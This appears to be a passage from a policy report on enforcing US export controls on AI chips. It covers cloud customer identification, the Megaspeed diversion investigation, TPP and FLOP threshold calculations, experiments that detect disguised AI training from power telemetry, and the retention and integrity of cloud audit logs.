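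Administrators' accounts are usually better evidence than ordinary logins. An administrator can add users, reset passwords and decide who sees the data, so whoever is really paying for the cluster will want someone they trust in that position. The provider can check the administrators' recovery email addresses and phone numbers, and whether users log in through single sign-on, which lets staff use their normal work accounts for outside services. If the Singapore company's users log in through the Hangzhou parent's system, the provider has a link between the companies that doesn't depend on anyone's declaration. But a tenant that rents whole servers can run its own access system on them, and the provider may then see only one administrator's account.

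Finally, the provider compares the size of the order with the customer's stated business. A company with six employees that makes chatbots for restaurants has no obvious use for 1,000 advanced chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check low for effectiveness, because a sophisticated buyer can set up or acquire a front company whose stated business would justify the order. The check also produces false alarms, because a well-funded AI start-up may have few staff and no revenue.

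### Who controlled Megaspeed

Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. Nvidia and the server makers had to identify Megaspeed as their customer, and Megaspeed had to identify the tenants who rented computing power from it.

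Megaspeed's ownership was difficult for outsiders to establish. In October 2025, Cheong and Lim (2025) tried to find Tan Yong Pong, the Singaporean behind the company, for *THE MEGASPEED MYSTERY*, an investigation for The Straits Times. His corporate interests extended to Malaysia, China and Taiwan, but his whereabouts were unclear. The address of Monster Investment, a firm he owned, was a co-working space, where a receptionist found no record of the firm among the members.

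Besides Tan, Alice Huang also had influence over Megaspeed. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes Huang, a Hong Kong resident who was then chief executive and chairperson, as one of the company's key controllers. Singapore's police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. Nvidia's general counsel later told a White House official that she was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she made out, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). A supplier that checked only the share register might have missed her influence.

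Megaspeed also had Chinese connections. TBPN Digest's *Singaporean firm Mega Speed scrutinized by US officials* (2025), a brief news summary, reports that the company split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. BIS has since listed "7Road International" as an alias of two Megaspeed companies, and 7Road is the name of a Chinese games company. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, found corporate records connecting Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment.

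These connections could determine whether the original chip sales were legal, because the sales would have needed licences if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese. But a former investor or parent does not determine where the present parent is, and neither government has publicly concluded that Megaspeed was Chinese-owned when it bought the chips.

### Its tenants and its missing chips

In *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, McQue (2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Selling such access was generally lawful at the time, but sending the chips to China without a licence would have been unlawful.

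Evidence of remote use could even help Megaspeed defend itself against the more serious allegation. If its records showed Chinese tenants using 10,000 chips in Malaysia throughout 2025, those chips could not have been in China that year. But this depends on the records being genuine, and they would come from the company under investigation.

Inspections are the main evidence that the chips stayed where they should. BIS officers visited Megaspeed on 24 June 2025 and interviewed Huang. The Ministry of Home Affairs calls the visit a voluntary post-shipment check and says Singapore first learned of American interest in the company through it. Neither government's account gives the number of chips the officers found.

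Nvidia told CNBC in 2025 that it had visited several Megaspeed sites itself and found "a small commercial cloud" that US rules allowed, according to a report reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything in the right place. A month later it said it had checked additional warehouses that held the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips were there.

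Stanciuc describes two problems with these checks. Nvidia told American officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. There may be an innocent explanation, such as equipment that had moved or was in a subsidiary's name, but Nvidia declined to comment. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia's count of the chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. An inspector working from that count could have found every chip it included without noticing that 50,000 others had been left out.

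Even a perfect inventory of the servers would not have shown who was renting them. An inspector can read the serial number on a server in Malaysia, but needs the provider's account records to find out whether the person using it works for a local bank or a Chinese AI company.

### Imports after Nvidia's ban

Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, except for parts and replacements that the Commerce Department later allowed. But Stanciuc reports that, according to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. They were worth about $787 million (roughly $45,000 each), far more than a supply of spare parts would be.

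The imports do not necessarily mean that Nvidia broke its own ban, since server makers and resellers may have delivered chips they had already bought. But in the same month Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and that the government had said no. That is hard to reconcile with a complete ban five months earlier, unless Nvidia was describing a voluntary decision.

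The November imports may also have been lawful, because the general licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia began a year later. To prove a violation, an investigator would need to show that Megaspeed had a Chinese parent company, that the supplier knew the chips would go on to China, or that some other restriction applied. The trade records are still useful because they give the investigator a minimum number of chips to look for.

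### Where the investigations stand

The Department of Justice (2026) gave an official chronology in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, issued in mid-November 2026. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring identified suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The Department of Justice took over the lead in the criminal investigation after the June inspection. The statement refers to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" and announces no charge against the company.

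Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It told reporters that it ran a "legitimate and lawful business" and that Huang had left on 30 August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). It also said it had cooperated with American authorities and hired a US law firm to inventory all its chips. The inventory would be more convincing if the lawyers started from the suppliers' sales records, since a list that Megaspeed compiled might leave out chips it no longer had.

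On 23 November BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) explains that the companies now need a licence for every item subject to the EAR, and that BIS will normally refuse one. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, but did not state that a diversion had taken place.

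One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). If so, it already needed a licence for advanced chips because its parent is Chinese, and the listing extends that requirement to less sensitive items.

In February 2025, Singapore separately began investigating possible false declarations. The police wanted to know whether the servers had been sent on from Malaysia, which they could not establish from Singaporean declarations alone. The Ministry of Home Affairs complains that the American server maker Supermicro provided limited cooperation, and that repeated requests for help to the US Department of Justice and the FBI produced little.

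In February 2026 the police decided they had too little evidence to show that Huang had committed an offence connected with the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning. Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation, and none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began. On 24 November, Liang (2026) reported in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that both countries' investigations were continuing.

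| Allegation | Legal position | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed rented computing power to Chinese companies | Generally lawful before 19 November 2026; large rentals may now involve a licence | No charge announced |
| Megaspeed sent chips to China | Illegal without a licence | Under investigation; not proved |
| Megaspeed had a Chinese ultimate parent | Suppliers would have needed licences to sell it advanced chips | Reported links; no public finding |
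| Companies made false declarations about servers | An offence in Singapore | Insufficient evidence against Huang; inquiry into Megaspeed and six others continues |
| Huang gave police inaccurate information about her role | Singaporean law | Stern warning, not a conviction |

Identifying the user can be much simpler, as a rental in Indonesia shows. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, had gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta through the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. The tenant was a known Chinese company, so the main question was whether the law allowed the rental, and on the usual reading it did. A cluster of that size would be well over the threshold in the November 2026 rule. An investigator of a similar deal now could start with the tenant's name, whereas in Megaspeed's case it is unclear even who controls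 the provider.

### What the law requires providers to check

No general American rule appears to prescribe how a cloud provider must identify its customers, so each provider has to decide how many documents to collect and how often to repeat the checks. The pressure to identify customers comes mostly from the EAR's treatment of red flags and from BIS's expectations under the November 2026 rule.

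In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a more detailed duty that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report certain foreign customers that trained large AI models capable of assisting cyberattacks. The proposal relied on a 2021 presidential order about malicious use of American cloud services and a 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

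The proposal would have had a large gap in any case. It would not have required the Malaysian operator to identify the Singapore company, because the operator owns its servers and is neither an American provider nor a reseller of an American provider's services.

Exporters have a narrower duty for some chips sold to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets exporters apply to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to users in China and Macau, and the bureau decides case by case. The exporter must submit a description of the recipient's know-your-customer procedures, which must prevent remote access by military users, organisations on the Entity List and certain other barred parties.

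The exporter must also give BIS a list of the recipient's intended cloud customers that are located in China or seven other countries, or have an ultimate parent there. If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that neither the recipient nor its cloud customers will transfer model weights trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission. Now that the general control on weights is gone, such a condition may be one of the few remaining ways to restrict where a trained model goes.

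The KYC condition will be difficult to apply in China. In Malaysia, having a Chinese parent company sets a customer apart from most others, but nearly every customer of a Chinese data centre has one, so the data centre has to pick out the few that work for the military. It also has less reason than an American exporter to look hard for them. Even at Cadence, an American company, Chinese staff helped a military university buy under another name. The list also contains *intended* customers, so it will go out of date as tenants change.

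BIS says it will routinely check the accuracy of relevant parts of these certifications by any method it considers appropriate. That gives it a basis for asking questions, but it has no practical way to inspect a Chinese provider's customer files without cooperation in China.

### Auditing the checks

Avellar and Grunewald propose that independent auditors check suppliers' KYC work. An exporter would have to file a report on any customer that bought more than a set number of chips in 12 months. An accredited auditor or screening service would prepare the report in a standard format. It would cover the customer's owners, affiliations, sites and intended use, list any red flags, and explain how the exporter had resolved each one.

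BIS would then automatically compare the reports with export licences and shipment records, because an exporter could try to avoid scrutiny by not reporting a customer. If the records listed a shipment of 5,000 chips to a customer for whom the exporter had filed no report, the system would flag the omission. BIS officers would review the high-risk cases themselves.

The proposal fits chip sales better than cloud rentals. A rental produces no shipment record, so BIS would need to check the reports against some other record of large tenants, such as the provider's allocation logs or billing totals. The auditor would also need to see the evidence behind each report, such as register extracts and correspondence, because a form stating that the provider verified a customer's owners is of little use without it.

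Audits also cannot recover information that the provider never had. An auditor may find that the Malaysian operator followed every required step, even though the operator never learned about the hidden client in Beijing. The audit would help show that the operator acted in good faith, but the violation would continue. Avellar and Grunewald rate both enhanced KYC checks and audits of those checks as medium in effectiveness. These ratings are based on their own judgement rather than tests, so they cannot be used to estimate what percentage of front companies the checks would catch. No system for accrediting export auditors exists yet.

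### Why most flagged customers may be innocent

Even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms when violators are rare. Suppose 10,000 large cloud customers include 20 violators, and a screening system flags 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 2% of the lawful customers. It finds 18 of the 20 violators but also flags about 200 of the 9,980 lawful customers. About 218 customers are flagged, and roughly one in twelve of them is a violator.

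The provider therefore can't treat a flag as proof and needs a second check. Suppose this check catches 80% of the violators that the first one flagged and also flags 5% of the lawful customers.

| Stage | Violators flagged | Lawful customers flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 18 of 20 | About 200 of 9,980 | 8% |
| Both checks | About 14 of 20 | About 10 of 9,980 | 59% |

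The improvement depends on the second check adding different information. If the first system flagged a company because its director has the same name as someone on a sanctions list, a second database containing the same names will flag it again. Most of the 200 false alarms would remain. A date of birth, a payment record or a call to the company's engineers could clear the director, because none of them depends on the name match.

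The same problem affects the violators. A front company with carefully prepared papers may pass any number of checks that rely on them, so the second check should examine something the company finds harder to prepare, such as who controls the administrators' accounts. Adding a second check also means missing more violators. In the example, the two checks together miss about six, compared with two for the first check alone.

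A provider can also improve the results by choosing whom to screen. Suppose that 15 of the 20 violators are among 1,000 recently formed companies that rent through resellers. The first check alone would flag about 14 violators and 20 lawful companies in that group, so around 40% of its flags would be correct. The provider would miss the five violators among the other 9,000 customers unless it screened some of those customers too.

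## Measuring how much computing power a customer received and what it was used for

Suppose the Malaysian operator has established that its tenant's ultimate parent is in Hangzhou. Whether the operator needs a licence then depends mainly on how much computing power the tenant can use. The November 2026 remote access rule measures capacity, the rate at which the chips could work at full speed, in TPP. Thresholds for training AI models usually count the total number of operations over a period, in FLOP. BIS's abandoned control on model weights, for example, had a threshold of 10^26 operations. A tenant that keeps 1,000 chips busy for a year performs 8,760 times as many operations as one that uses them for an hour, but both have the same capacity.

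### Calculating TPP from a data sheet

TPP is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia rates the server version of its H100 at about 989.4 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.4 × 16, or about 15,830. The chip works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the product is the same. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary of the 2025 framework by the law firm Perkins Coie, gives a similar figure by equating 790,000,000 TPP with about 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 each.

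At 15,830 TPP each, about 758 H100s reach the rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. But an invoice that lists only "H100" is not enough to apply this figure, because Nvidia also sells a slower plug-in card version, and it takes about 992 of those to reach the threshold.

Data sheets can also mislead because Nvidia often advertises a rate for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. This is double the ordinary rate, which the EAR use. An investigator who used the sparse rate would put the threshold at about 379 H100s and could accuse a provider that was well within the limit.

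| Nvidia chip | Peak rate (trillions of operations per second) | Bit length | TPP | Chips that fit within 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, plug-in card | 756 | 16 | 12,096 | 992 |
| H100, server version | 989.4 | 16 | 15,830 | 758 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 16 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 200 |

The EAR use the bit length that gives the highest TPP, so the TPP of the GB300, which Megaspeed imported in November 2025, is higher than the roughly 40,000 calculated from its 8-bit rate. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, and three racks exceed the threshold. If a tenant rents several types of chip, the investigator adds up their TPP. For example, 400 H100s and 160 B200s have a combined TPP of about 12,090,000.

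TPP leaves out memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because their peak rates are equal, but its larger and faster memory lets it answer more user questions per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) accounted for this in its January policy on sales to China, which sets separate limits on TPP and memory bandwidth. The 12,000,000 threshold is based only on TPP.

### Auditing one customer's computing power

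Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits." They wrote before the remote access rule existed and were thinking of a possible limit on the FLOP that a foreign provider could supply to certain customers. But these audits would also collect most of the records needed to measure capacity.

The provider first compiles its allocation logs and billing or usage records for the period, linked to each customer's unique identifier. It adds telemetry (automatic measurements from the equipment), such as power draw or how heavily the chips were used. In the Malaysian case, the allocation log might show that the tenant had 750 H100s for 90 days. Those chips have a combined capacity of about 11,870,000 TPP, just under the threshold.

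The provider then calculates the work done:

FLOP = peak rate × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation here is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieved. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At an assumed 40%, the tenant's total is:

(9.894 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 × 750 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text. The tenant could therefore have trained a model with 70 billion parameters on about 5.5 trillion tokens. At the same pace, it would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the capacity threshold. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train the kind of model that the old weights control targeted.

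The investigator then adds up all the customer's jobs and compares the total with the hours on its bills. The customer should have paid for 750 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 1,620,000 chip-hours. If the bills show 1,700,000, they include 80,000 chip-hours that aren't in the allocation log. The difference could be 37 extra chips for the whole period or 1,000 extra chips for a little over three days, and either would put the customer over the threshold. It could also be a billing error or a charge for chips that the customer reserved but never received, so the investigator has to check the individual invoices.

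Bills alone cannot show whether a customer crossed the threshold. A tenant with 1,500 H100s for 45 days pays for the same 1,620,000 chip-hours as the tenant with 750 for 90 days, and does the same amount of work at the same utilisation. But the 1,500 chips have a capacity of about 23,700,000 TPP, nearly twice the limit. Only the allocation log shows how many chips each tenant had at once.

Under the proposal, providers would report each customer's total FLOP twice a year to BIS or an accredited auditor. To enforce the current rule, BIS would also need the customer's largest allocation and its date. Even then, it would learn of some violations months late. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits' effectiveness as medium and call them relatively invasive, so they suggest auditing only customers above a certain number of chip-hours per quarter in high-risk places.

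### How wrong the FLOP estimate can be

Many providers don't measure utilisation as a share of peak arithmetic. Avellar and Grunewald would let these providers estimate FLOP from billed hours and a default utilisation, or from power consumption. The estimate from billed hours depends heavily on the default.

| Actual utilisation | Work done by 750 H100s in 90 days | Error if the provider assumes 40% |
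|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Estimate is twice the true figure |
| 30% | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | A third too high |
| 40% | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | None |
| 50% | 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP | A fifth too low |
| 60% | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | A third too low |

The word "utilisation" also causes confusion. Nvidia's utilisation counter measures the share of time a chip is busy, but a chip can be busy all day and still run at a third of its peak rate. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of data centres' power use, puts utilisation in training at close to 80%. If that figure is the share of time the chips are busy rather than the share of their peak rate, a provider that used it in the formula could get an estimate twice as high as it should be.

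The calculation above uses the H100's 16-bit rate, but a customer that trained with 8-bit numbers could have performed twice as many operations in the same time. The provider normally doesn't know which the customer used. Combined with the earlier uncertainty, this means the tenant's work could be anywhere from 1.2 × 10^24 to 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. TPP avoids the bit-length problem because it multiplies speed by bit length, which largely cancels out the difference in speed.

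Power readings can help a provider estimate roughly how much computing a customer did. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which servers with H100 chips peaked at 8.4 kilowatts during training, below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2. A provider that divided the reading by the rating would think a server at its observed peak was only 82% loaded, so it should calibrate its estimates on its own machines. Calibrated estimates can still be too high, because a chip can use a lot of power moving data in and out of memory while doing little arithmetic.

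None of these errors affects the capacity figure of 11,870,000 TPP. To calculate it, the provider only needs to know which chips the tenant had and when.

### Two sites and two providers

Now suppose the tenant rents 750 H100s from the Malaysian operator and another 750 from an unrelated provider in Thailand. Together the chips have a capacity of about 23,700,000 TPP and can perform 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Each site is just under the limit on its own, and the rule apparently does not add them together because they are not linked data centres in Morrison Foerster's sense.

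The tenant might link the sites itself by training one model across both. This is difficult over an ordinary connection. The updates for a model with 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, total 140 gigabytes and take almost two minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. If each training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. But researchers have developed methods that exchange updates only once every few hundred steps. With an exchange every 500 steps, sending updates would take about two minutes in every 85, which would hardly slow the training.

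Each provider might notice regular bursts of 140 gigabytes going to the other's addresses. This traffic probably wouldn't make two unrelated businesses linked data centres under the rule, and neither would necessarily know what the tenant was doing. The tenant could also avoid this traffic by training a different model at each site.

A limit on FLOP would be harder to evade by splitting the work, provided someone could add up the parts. Avellar and Grunewald think this would require providers to share customer data through a common platform, as banks share information to detect fraud. The providers would need to identify customers by their ultimate parent company, because the tenant could use its Singapore subsidiary in Malaysia and a different subsidiary in Thailand. If the limit were on capacity, they would also need to share rental dates. A customer that rents 750 chips in Malaysia until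 March and 750 in Thailand from April never has more than 750 at once, although the computation from both rentals adds up.

### What a provider can tell without reading the data

A provider may also want to know what the customer used the chips for, and it can often make a reasonable guess without seeing the customer's files. Possible uses include training, in which a developer repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, and inference, which means running a finished model, for example to answer users' questions. The customer may also be doing scientific computing, such as weather simulation, which may not involve AI.

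| Evidence | Training | Inference for the public | Scientific computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Close to the maximum for long periods, with regular dips | Rises and falls with users' requests | Depends on the program; often regular |
| Traffic between chips | Heavy and in a repeating pattern | Usually within small groups of chips | Heavy in some simulations, light in others |
| Traffic with the outside | Large transfers at the start and end | Constant small exchanges with many addresses | Mostly data in and results out |
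| Length of job | Days to months | Runs as a continuous service | Often hours or days |

According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, training typically keeps thousands of chips at or near their rated power for several days to several months, while demand from inference varies irregularly. The chips in a training run also repeatedly calculate and then exchange results in step, so their power use peaks at the same moments. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* cites a study of cloud data centres in which these simultaneous peaks left training clusters with about 3% spare power capacity, compared with about 21% for inference.

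These signs are less reliable for some newer kinds of work. A company can run a model for weeks to write training examples for another model. This is inference, but it has no public users and may keep the chips at a steady high load. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and the developer adjusts its weights according to how good the answers are, so much of a training run is inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that as training and inference become more alike, they may become harder to tell apart by their physical signatures.

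### Experiments in recognising training

Three experiments published between June and October 2026 each used a different kind of sensor to test how well such measurements identify training, including training that someone has tried to disguise.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The runs covered training, inference and other work such as simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They then tested whether a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, could identify training in unfamiliar runs. It was right 98.2% of the time and mistook about 3% of the non-training samples for training.

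A 3% error rate matters when a provider monitors customers continuously. A month contains 86,400 half-minute samples, so even a customer that never trains anything could set off about 2,600 false alarms per chip each month. The provider should therefore look for customers whose samples are mostly flagged instead of reacting to each alarm. This doesn't help if the classifier consistently mistakes a lawful program for training.

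Rahman and Tajdari also tried to evade the classifier over five rounds, retraining it after each one. Their many disguises included slowing the chips down, mixing training with inference and imitating cryptocurrency mining. In the last round, they had a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy rated training as unlikely. This evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining on other disguises from that round, the classifier caught 43% to 87% of the training under a disguise it had not seen. It was at least 99.6% accurate on training spread over several chips, but the largest of these tests used only eight.

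One argument is that energy use gives the defender a lasting advantage, because processing a token takes about three times as much computation in training as in inference. However, a provider doesn't know how many tokens the customer processed. A chip running at full power all day could have trained a model on a certain amount of text or run one on three times as much, using similar energy either way. To tell these apart, the provider needs the pattern of power use as well as the total.

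In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current in a chip's power cables with an external probe clamped around them. Each recording lasted five seconds, with 10 million readings a second. With 930 recordings from a single Nvidia H200, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs, their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights.

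They then disguised the training in four ways and tested a classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises. The fourth mixed inference with a light form of training that adjusts only a small set of added weights, so the updates were short and infrequent. The classifier caught 48% to 88% of these recordings, and at least 98% after the researchers added a rule to detect the dip. Every training recording in the main set contained a complete weight update, but a five-second sample of a large real training run might not.

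The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. With a 69% reduction, a job that would have taken 90 days on 750 chips takes more than 290 days. A customer can make up the time by renting more chips, but one with 750 is already close to the capacity threshold.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a meter on a whole building's electricity supply would be enough to detect training. An outside inspector could install one without access to the chips. Training alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, and they relied on this rhythm. The timing drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon fails. Their method divides a five-minute recording into short overlapping pieces, finds the strongest frequencies in each, and searches for a rhythm that changes only gradually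 from one piece to the next.

In simulations, this method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, so ordinary electricity-billing data would not be enough. Of eight ways to hide training, only drastically varying the amount of work in each step defeated the method. That hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale trials, varying the work this way increased the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%.

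These results come from a simulated data centre. Equipment other than AI chips can produce a similar pattern of power use, and a large enough battery could smooth the pattern out. The simulations assumed that one job used most of the building's power. A tenant with 750 chips in a data centre of 50,000 has only 1.5% of them, so the provider would probably have to meter that tenant's racks separately.

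| Experiment | Sensor | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from the chip, once a second | 98.2% accuracy, including disguises the classifier had learned | 43–87% of training caught when the disguise was new |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's power cables | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught; at least 98% with an added rule |
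| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole building | At least 96% of training caught | At least 87% caught over a day |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the researchers used different samples, disguises and lengths of observation. The results do suggest that hiding training takes the customer extra time or money. No published test has shown how well any of these methods works on hundreds of chips in a commercial cloud.

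### Encryption, bare-metal servers and privacy promises

As with copied weights, encryption hides the content of network traffic but not its size or timing. Some recent chips can also keep data encrypted in memory while they work on it, which prevents the provider from inspecting the model. The provider can still measure how much power the chips draw, and it knows how many it assigned to the customer.

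Bare-metal rental, in which the customer gets whole servers and installs its own operating system, is a bigger obstacle. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer does not control the operating system. A bare-metal customer does, so it may be able to block or change the chip's readings before the provider receives them. The provider then has to rely on equipment outside the server, such as network switches and rack power meters. Large customers that train models often prefer bare metal for its speed, so a provider may know least about what its largest customers are doing.

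Many providers also promise not to look at customers' data. Rahman and Tajdari consider their method compatible with privacy because it doesn't use the customer's files, weights or training data. That is reasonable for readings taken once a second but may not hold for faster, more detailed measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights. A provider that installed a probe this fast would have to assure customers that nobody could use the recordings to copy their models. The provider's contract with customers may also allow it to use power readings for maintenance and billing but not to pass them to a government.

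### When the quantity is enough

Under the current rule, a provider may not need to classify the work. BIS says it wants to restrict computing power on a scale that companies could use for "training or running" advanced models. The classifiers' errors therefore matter little for the threshold, because the provider can check whether a customer has reached it from the allocation log and the data sheet.

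The exception for commercial recommender systems is harder to check, because none of the three experiments tried to distinguish training a recommender system from training a language model. If a Chinese retailer claims the exception, power readings could show that it trained a model, but the provider would need other evidence of what kind. The provider could ask for technical documents or permission to inspect a job, or compare the retailer's workload with that of a known recommender system.

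The amount of computing power a customer uses is also a poor guide to some of the most dangerous uses. Avellar and Grunewald point out that weapons development may not require an exceptionally large amount. A customer working on a biological weapon with 50 H100s would have less than 7% of the threshold capacity. Even if a classifier correctly labelled the work as training, the provider could not learn from that label what the model was for.

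## Turning cloud logs into records that a court or regulator can rely on

Suppose that at 14:02 on 3 June 2027 the Malaysian operator assigns another 253 H100 chips to its tenant. This raises the tenant's total from 9,000,000 TPP to about 13,000,000, which takes it over the threshold. The operator's system records the time, account number and number of chips in one line of the allocation log. That line could decide a case years later, but only if it has been kept unaltered, investigators can obtain it and a judge accepts it as evidence.

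### What cloud providers record by default

According to their manuals, the three largest cloud companies, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, automatically record changes to a customer's setup, such as starting a server or giving a colleague access, so an investigator can normally expect to find these records. The companies generally don't record who reads a stored file unless the customer asks them to.

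According to AWS's *Logging data events*, the CloudTrail logging service does not record reads of individual files by default, and AWS charges extra to record them. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says that logs of data access are off by default for every service except BigQuery, its data-analysis service, because they can take up a lot of space. Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage* says that the storage service keeps no log of data access until the customer chooses where to send it.

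Cloud providers' automatic records don't last long. AWS gives customers a searchable history of the past 90 days, and Microsoft's cloud keeps records for the same period, according to the security company Trend Micro. In 2019, Google Cloud listed retention periods of 400 days for administrative records and 30 days for records of data access. Customers who want to keep copies for longer have to arrange it themselves.

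| Provider | Starting a server or changing access | Reading a stored file | Default retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Recorded automatically | Off; costs extra | 90 days for automatic records |
| Google Cloud | Always recorded; customer can't turn it off | Off, except in BigQuery | 400 days for administrative records, 30 days for data access (2019) |
| Microsoft | Recorded automatically | Off | 90 days for automatic records |

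These defaults suit a case about rented chips better than one about copied weights. A provider that follows them will usually have a record of a customer starting a server, but the Californian developer may have no record of anyone reading its weights.

Short log retention makes the weights case even harder. In the earlier example, somebody copied the weights on or after 3 March, and a similar model appeared in Shanghai on 20 September. By then, a 90-day log history would go back only to 22 June, so it would not show who changed the access permissions in March, but a 400-day history would.

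Even a log of reads may lack a useful IP address. If the thief used a Google server that is rented by another organisation and has no public IP address, Google replaces the server's internal IP address with a generic label. The log still contains the email address of the account that read the file, so the investigator would start there.

The EAR's five-year record duty doesn't fill these gaps, because it covers only records that a company made or obtained. Avellar and Grunewald add that the ordinary duty doesn't cover inventory logs, so an operator may not have to keep a running list of which chips it has. The five years run from the latest of several events, including the export, any known reexport and the end of the transaction, so if a lease ends in 2030, the company may have to keep its records until 2035.

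The government generally has five years from an EAR violation to seek a civil penalty or bring criminal charges. A log deleted after 90 days is available for about a twentieth of that period. Congress extended the period for most sanctions violations to ten years in 2024, and OFAC extended its recordkeeping requirement to match, so a provider with customers in sanctioned countries has reason to keep its logs that long.

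### Whether anyone has changed the entry

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. The logging system calculates a hash of each entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, entry *n*)

Suppose that in 2028 someone at the operator changes 253 chips to 25, which would put the tenant back under the threshold. The hash of that entry changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor who received a later hash before the change will find that it no longer matches the log.

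AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes how a commercial service makes tampering with its logs detectable. CloudTrail hashes each log file it delivers. Every hour it lists the new hashes in a digest file, adds the signature of the previous digest, and signs the result with a private key that the customer doesn't have. If a customer deletes a log file, its hash remains in the digest and reveals the deletion. But the check covers only what happens to a file after CloudTrail delivers it, and the customer can turn the check off.

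The Malaysian operator runs its own logging system. If it holds every copy of the chain, it can change the entry and recalculate all the later hashes. It therefore needs to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside the company, such as an auditor or a timestamping service. The timestamping service signs the hash with the current time, which proves that the log existed in that form by then, but not that the operator assigned the chips at 14:02 or assigned them at all.

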